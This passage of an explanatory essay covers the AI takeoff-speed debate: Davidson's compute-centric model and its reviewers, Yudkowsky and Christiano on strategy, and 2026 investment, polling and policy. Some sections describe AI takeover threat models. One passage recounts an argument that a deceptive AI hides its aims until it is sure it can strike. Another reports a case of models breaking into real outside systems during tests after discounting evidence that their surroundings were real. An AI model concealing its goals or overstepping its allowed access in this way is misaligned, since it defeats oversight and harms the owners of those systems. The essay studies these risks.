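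Davidson's central value was 1.25, within a range of 0.8 to 5. Image recognition data had given about 2.5, but he halved this because researchers get much clearer feedback on a standard test than they would when working towards AGI. His central value is only slightly above the threshold, and his range extends below it, so the model leaves open whether software would accelerate by itself.

Davidson considered the question separately in an appendix and put the probability at about 65 percent. He started at 50 percent for gains in efficiency alone, raised it to 85 percent because researchers could also make AI more capable, and then lowered it because progress might depend on more experiments or larger computers. A comparison of chess programs from 1998 and 2021 tested whether progress depended on larger computers, but the results were ambiguous. The newer program needed 100 times less computing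 power to match the old one at the old scale and 500 times less at a larger scale, which suggests that bigger computers had made the new algorithms more valuable. But the newer program's lead in rating points was smaller at the larger scale.

Davidson expected a software-only acceleration to multiply AI's research output by a few hundred before it slowed. Each doubling would take less time than the one before, but more than half as long if there were any diminishing returns at all. He concluded that an abrupt change was more likely to come from a quick transition to AGI than from what AGIs did afterwards. Even so, he expected less than a year between AGI and AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, unless people chose to slow down.

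### The results

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the group programmed the model and ran it with 10,000 combinations of inputs. The table gives the number of years from 20 percent to full automation, assuming full automation happens by 2100.

| Estimate | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with Davidson's main training requirement (median about 10³⁶) | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
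| Simulations with a lower requirement (median about 10³¹) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own judgement, June 2023 | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

The median of 2.9 years is shorter than the central case's five years, partly because Davidson threw out combinations implying that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy, which reduced the typical gap. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

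The training requirement had the most influence on takeoff speed, followed by the size of the gap, the loss from having many researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. The first two are also among the least certain inputs. For a fixed training requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up the rest of the work.

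Davidson also applied Christiano's test. Takeoff was slow by that standard in 74 percent of the main simulations, close to Christiano's estimate of about 70 percent, but in only 49 percent of the simulations that used the lower requirement. The result therefore depends heavily on the requirement, which is uncertain by several factors of ten.

Davidson's forecast changed little between the draft and the final report. He introduced the draft in January 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, giving a 25 percent chance of a takeoff shorter than one year, 50 percent for under three years and 80 percent for under ten. That March he presented it, still as a draft, at the event described in GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The final report in June gave the same 50 and 80 percent estimates.

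### What the reviewers disputed

One reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer thought the project was close to the best this kind of analysis could do, but objected to several of its assumptions.

Davidson's model multiplies hardware by software, which implies that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The reviewer cited evidence that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, gain a larger advantage over an older design as training runs grow. The model would undervalue that one improvement about 150-fold between the scale of 2022 training runs and the scale Davidson's model requires for AGI. Three such improvements would make it wrong by a factor of several million. Davidson acknowledged a related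 problem, that the first algorithm to achieve a new ability often needs far less compute than any earlier algorithm would have. He listed how to model software progress better as an open question.

The reviewer also thought that new techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out intermediate steps, might lead to AGI within a few years. Developers have since made long chains of reasoning central to their best models, so this was a good guess about where progress would come from. Davidson's framework can represent part of the effect by letting AI think for longer instead of requiring a larger training run. Including this trade-off moved his central date for AGI about five years earlier.

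The reviewer's criticism about the size of the gap pointed towards a slower takeoff. The reviewer argued that comparisons of brain size give at most a minimum for the gap, since AI may be good at some tasks long before others. Davidson should therefore, in the reviewer's view, give more weight to the largest of these minimums instead of averaging them with the rest. Davidson had made a similar point in the January post, where he noted that such comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale.

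The assumption of continuity matters most for the debate with Yudkowsky. Davidson put the chance of a large discontinuity around human-level AI at about 6 percent. He started from AI Impacts' finding that roughly half of its 38 trends contained a substantial jump, and divided by four because the group had gone looking for jumps. He divided by four again because AGI is so broad and recent progress had been smooth, and then doubled the result in response to an argument about chimpanzees and humans. Each adjustment is a rough judgement, and omitting either division would raise the estimate to about 25 percent.

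Chip supply could slow a takeoff down, because manufacturers depend on a very complex supply chain. Davidson based his growth rate for chip supply on past semiconductor sales, the time it takes to build a factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. But his shortest takeoffs depend mainly on developers taking over chips that already exist. He estimated that the largest training run could grow 1,000 to 10,000 times just by using a greater share of the world's chips, though only 10 to 100 times by 2030. If developers use up this room for growth before AI reaches the 20 percent mark, a takeoff of under a year becomes harder to achieve.

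The reviewer objected that growth can run away only if the delay between inventing better software and using it shrinks towards zero. Davidson expected short delays in AI research and chipmaking, which have fewer regulators and no wary customers to satisfy. In the wider economy, he expected firms to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20 percent of tasks to using it for more than 95 percent, provided the AI did what people wanted. In his own forecast, he lengthened the model's typical takeoff by about 30 percent to allow for such frictions, and added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under a year, mostly to allow for jumps.

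The reviewer also wanted some validation, such as starting the model in 2012 and checking whether it predicted the next ten years. Scott Alexander noted in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) that Davidson had assumed the "wake-up" would come around 2034, which already seemed far too late in June 2023. The investment boom of the following years supports his view. An earlier rush of spending brings AGI closer, but it also uses up some of the spare chips that make a very short takeoff possible.

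### How much of Yudkowsky's case it answers

In Davidson's model, AI's share of research rises step by step and progress speeds up along the way, which counters the claim that self-improvement must begin suddenly. He argued that Yudkowsky had given reasons to expect progress to accelerate, but none to expect the transition to take days instead of years. He thought the reactor analogy showed only that a very fast transition was logically possible, and he wanted someone to work out which features of AI would make one likely.

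The model also addresses the objection about regulation, since the feedback runs mainly through laboratories and chip factories. Davidson partly agreed with Yudkowsky on this point. He thought there was about a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it became able to disempower humanity.

The model assumes that, with enough compute, developers could have trained AGI using the methods of 2020. Yudkowsky expected somebody to find a deeper kind of system that made such comparisons irrelevant, and Alexander concluded that Davidson had mostly assumed this would not happen. Alexander quoted Davidson's answer to a variant of the cheetah analogy, in which evolution selects for speed and happens to produce humans, who build rockets. Davidson said that such a history would be two or three times as likely in a world where a new technique could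 improve AI enormously within months. He changed his view only slightly, because the history was a single, imaginary case and evolution differs from organised research. Anyone who finds the story more convincing than Davidson did has little reason to trust the three-year median.

### Later models

Researchers have since replaced some of the model's weaker parts. Davidson had simply assumed how fast spending would grow after the wake-up. Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, instead calculates investment from the returns that AI is expected to bring, so expecting future automation can cause spending to surge.

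Davidson returned to software in 2025 and estimated what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. He gave about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. On these estimates, a marked acceleration is more likely than not, but the most extreme version of FOOM is unlikely.

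The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published a model at the end of 2025 that separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. An AI that writes nearly all of a laboratory's code may speed up research only modestly if people choose the experiments and computing power limits how many they can run. Davidson's model measures automation as a single share of tasks, so it does not capture this difference well.

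## What did each view imply for strategy, and has the expected warning come?

Takeoff speed mattered to both sides because it affects what people can do about the danger. In a slow takeoff, developers can test safety methods on AI that cannot yet kill everyone, and use that AI to help with safety research. Rival firms and countries will have similar systems, so none can easily overpower the rest, and governments have reason to act before the danger peaks. In a fast takeoff, people must do nearly all of this work beforehand, without the most relevant systems to study and probably without much public support.

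### The first critical attempt

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI intelligent enough to kill everybody if its goals are wrong. He accepted that researchers can learn from weaker systems, but he expected many problems to appear only in more intelligent ones, where a fatal mistake would leave nobody alive to correct it.

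Deception could also hide the warning signs that make a slow takeoff look safer. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions would do nothing suspicious, for fear of discovery, while one certain of hiding everything would strike. Operators would probably be pleased with an earlier system that avoided whatever they disapproved of.

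Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that there is only one critical attempt, but thought researchers could learn a great deal before it, for example by producing and studying deception in weaker models. He also thought training would discourage an AI from concealing its abilities, because developers reward impressive results. He expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it would also greatly speed up alignment research.

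He admitted one serious weakness in this picture. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. Developers may therefore not use the chance to experiment that a slow takeoff gives them.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky thought one careful developer wouldn't be enough, because he estimated that two years after the first developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He therefore thought somebody would have to use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act", an action that prevents any later AI from destroying the world. His usual example was having an AI build tiny machines that destroy every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He didn't recommend this, and meant it only as a slight overestimate of the power required. He argued that any AI powerful enough to stop everyone else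 would also be powerful enough to be dangerous.

Christiano thought it was misguided to look for a single decisive act. He argued that aligned AI could reduce the danger in smaller ways, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow. He also pointed out that a laboratory able to shut down the world's computers could impose any new order it liked, and that governments would see this as a threat to their existence. He thought success through ordinary policy would be unusual by historical standards, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky thought survival was by any means.

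Part of this disagreement comes from takeoff speed, since small steps take time and require capable AI to carry them out. But a slow takeoff doesn't fully resolve Yudkowsky's concern. If one unaligned system could defeat many aligned ones, the caution of most developers would not help much.

### A decisive lead in a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff might also let one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) started from Christiano's description of the future as an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the leading country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough.

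He thought leads of that length were fairly common in technology, and that a company could keep its discoveries secret long enough. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, for example, the Soviet Union took four years longer to build its first bomb. AI companies could also survive for years on investors' money without selling products that rivals might copy. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would become able to take over the world, even in Christiano's kind of future.

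A few months later he noticed a mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a field produces 10 ideas a year and one company is 30 ideas, or three years, ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster, the others can find those 30 ideas in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 300 secret ideas.

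A company that made all its own progress could manage this, since its research would speed up as well. But if 90 percent of its new ideas came from public research, its rivals would benefit from them too, and its lead in time would shrink sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He still thought a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff could probably gain a decisive advantage.

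Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company could gain control of its government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism aided by AI, and that the AI might by then control the company. A slow takeoff therefore offers less protection if the leading laboratories share less of their research.

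### Does speed change the safety work?

Yudkowsky thought even a slow takeoff would probably end in disaster. He imagined a scenario in which advanced language models persuade voters to open borders and allow more housing, and world output doubles in four years as a result. Developers then build AGI and, in his words, "everyone still dies". He thought wealth from weaker AI would not solve alignment, and that if the first developers hesitated, somebody else would go ahead.

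Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, also doubted that the answer mattered much, for a different reason. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he noted that Christiano's "slow" takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast, so even fully resolving the dispute would have few implications for safety work. He thought it more useful to compare both men's views with the mainstream expectation, or with Hanson's view that AGI will merely move the economy onto a steeper growth curve.

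Some alignment researchers made the opposite case in 2022. They argued that in a fast takeoff the danger would never look much more obvious than it did then, so people already worried about catastrophe would do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, companies would run into milder forms of the same problems and put many more people to work on them. For example, engineers would try using AI to help check other AI anyway, because the technique is so obvious. In that case, they concluded, researchers worried about catastrophe should predict what industry will neglect and work on that.

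The main objection is that companies fix the problems their customers can see. Training an AI to win people's approval may teach it to hide its faults, and the product that looks best may be the one whose faults are hardest to notice. Some research also takes years no matter how many people work on it, which is a reason to start early even if takeoff is slow. These objections suggest that industry will leave some of the most important work undone, but they don't restore Ngo's conclusion, because identifying that work still requires a view about what the years before AGI will be like.

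The Global Priorities Project, a research group, recommended hedging by pushing for a slow takeoff whenever possible while aiming current research mainly at a fast one. A slow takeoff would leave much more time for safety work. In a fast takeoff, fewer people would have time to contribute, and each extra piece of work would count for more.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents a more contentious strategy, which it associates with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The argument is that a slow takeoff is safer, that it is more likely if AGI comes soon, and that a year during takeoff is worth more than a year before it. If so, it could be safer to hurry. Davidson's results, in his report for Open Philanthropy, cast doubt on the second claim. He explained that if AGI is easy to build, developers have less far to go from useful AI to AGI and more unused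 chips to bring into training, so AGI arrives sooner and takeoff is also faster.

### Preparing for a takeoff of a few years

Davidson's median of three years would leave little time to set up safeguards after the danger became obvious. In a talk, Davidson advised laboratories to watch for signs that AI was speeding up its own development. They could track the pace of software progress, test whether AI can complete difficult research tasks by itself, and use surveys and randomised trials to measure how much more their employees achieve with it. Laboratories should have outside oversight and good information security before these signs appear.

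All of these signs would appear inside laboratories, perhaps well before they showed up in economic statistics. Davidson still expected a substantial economic warning in most cases. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he predicted that AI would be able to do more than 60 percent of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85 percent, before it could disempower humanity. But laboratories might keep their best systems for research instead of selling them. Unaligned AI could also have a sudden impact if many systems realised together that they could take control. He thought people should definitely slow the step from AGI to far more capable AI.

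### Money and chips

Christiano's predictions about the years before the most powerful AI were specific enough to check. In 2021 he expected Google alone to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. He expected chipmakers to expand enormously and bid up the prices of their inputs, and soaring company valuations to finance still more research. He guessed that spending on AI and hardware research would reach trillions of dollars, compared with about $110 billion a year at the time. Yudkowsky called this scenario "pretty darn prohibited" under his model because he expected regulation to keep AI from earning the necessary profits. The next day he said AGI might come out of a gold rush after all.

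Much of the expected gold rush in AI investment has happened. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that Anthropic had raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public. That is about eight times Christiano's estimate of the world's yearly spending on AI research in 2021. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading.

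Chip inputs have become scarce too. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) cites estimates from the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory-chip capacity, and that the average smartphone will cost about 29 percent more in 2026 than in 2025.

These figures favour Christiano, but they don't confirm his whole prediction. A valuation in the trillions reflects the profits investors expect, not trillions spent on research or earned in revenue. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that Tesla and Bitcoin soared in value without much effect on housing or steel. He had made an exception for coding tools, a lightly regulated product whose income he said might jump, and part of the boom came from them. He did worse on self-driving cars. He said he expected AGI to kill everyone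 before anyone commercialised them, then softened this two months later to a very tentative guess. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

The economic transformation that Christiano expected has not arrived. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, helped by investment in AI, according to Axios in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). Doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. So far, Yudkowsky's expectation of ordinary growth has been more accurate than his doubts about investment.

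### Public alarm

In a 2018 essay, Christiano predicted that by the time incredibly powerful AI emerges, "probably everyone is already freaking out." Yudkowsky imagined that many people would privately wonder whether he was right but would feel unable to say so because of public opinion. Americans now express concern about AI openly. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) includes a Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

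A poll can't show how strongly people feel or what they would give up to reduce the risk. Those in charge don't agree either. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that the US president dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity. This combination fits Christiano's later view better than it fits his essay. By 2022 he thought that there might be no "fire alarm" and that people probably wouldn't reach a strong consensus until AI already posed a serious risk each year.

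AI systems have provided more direct warnings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. On the slow view, people should learn about alignment from failures like these, which they survive and can study.

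### The government response

Yudkowsky was most pessimistic about whether anyone would act on visible danger. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said the most likely single outcome was that governments would not react. He gave any particular government, such as that of the United States or Britain, a more than 50 percent chance of preparing no better than it had for pandemics before 2020 or mortgage defaults before 2007. If governments did react, he expected astonishing incompetence, and cited the US drug regulator, which stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests.

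Ngo objected that Yudkowsky was choosing the most pessimistic lessons. The pandemic also showed that governments would restrict new technologies at enormous expense, and many countries imposed lockdowns of unprecedented severity. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen lockdowns. Christiano, however, moved towards Yudkowsky's view. In 2019 he had thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to such a challenge, and Covid lowered his confidence.

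The US government has now acted on AI before a catastrophe. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the accord is not specifically about AI that surpasses humans. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

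This counts against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's forecast, that governments would do nothing, but it doesn't yet show that they will respond competently. As of 5 December neither deadline has passed, and the companies' commitments are voluntary. Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

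Outside auditors could make a real difference if companies give them enough access. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, the evaluation group METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as the models improve.

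The six companies that agreed to hire auditors are all American. Yudkowsky thought the most cooperation anyone could reasonably hope for was what the United States and the Soviet Union had achieved to avoid nuclear war, including a direct line between their leaders. *AI 2040*, a later policy roadmap by Kokotajlo and others, is more ambitious. It proposes that the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other, so that neither has to race and both can delay superintelligence.
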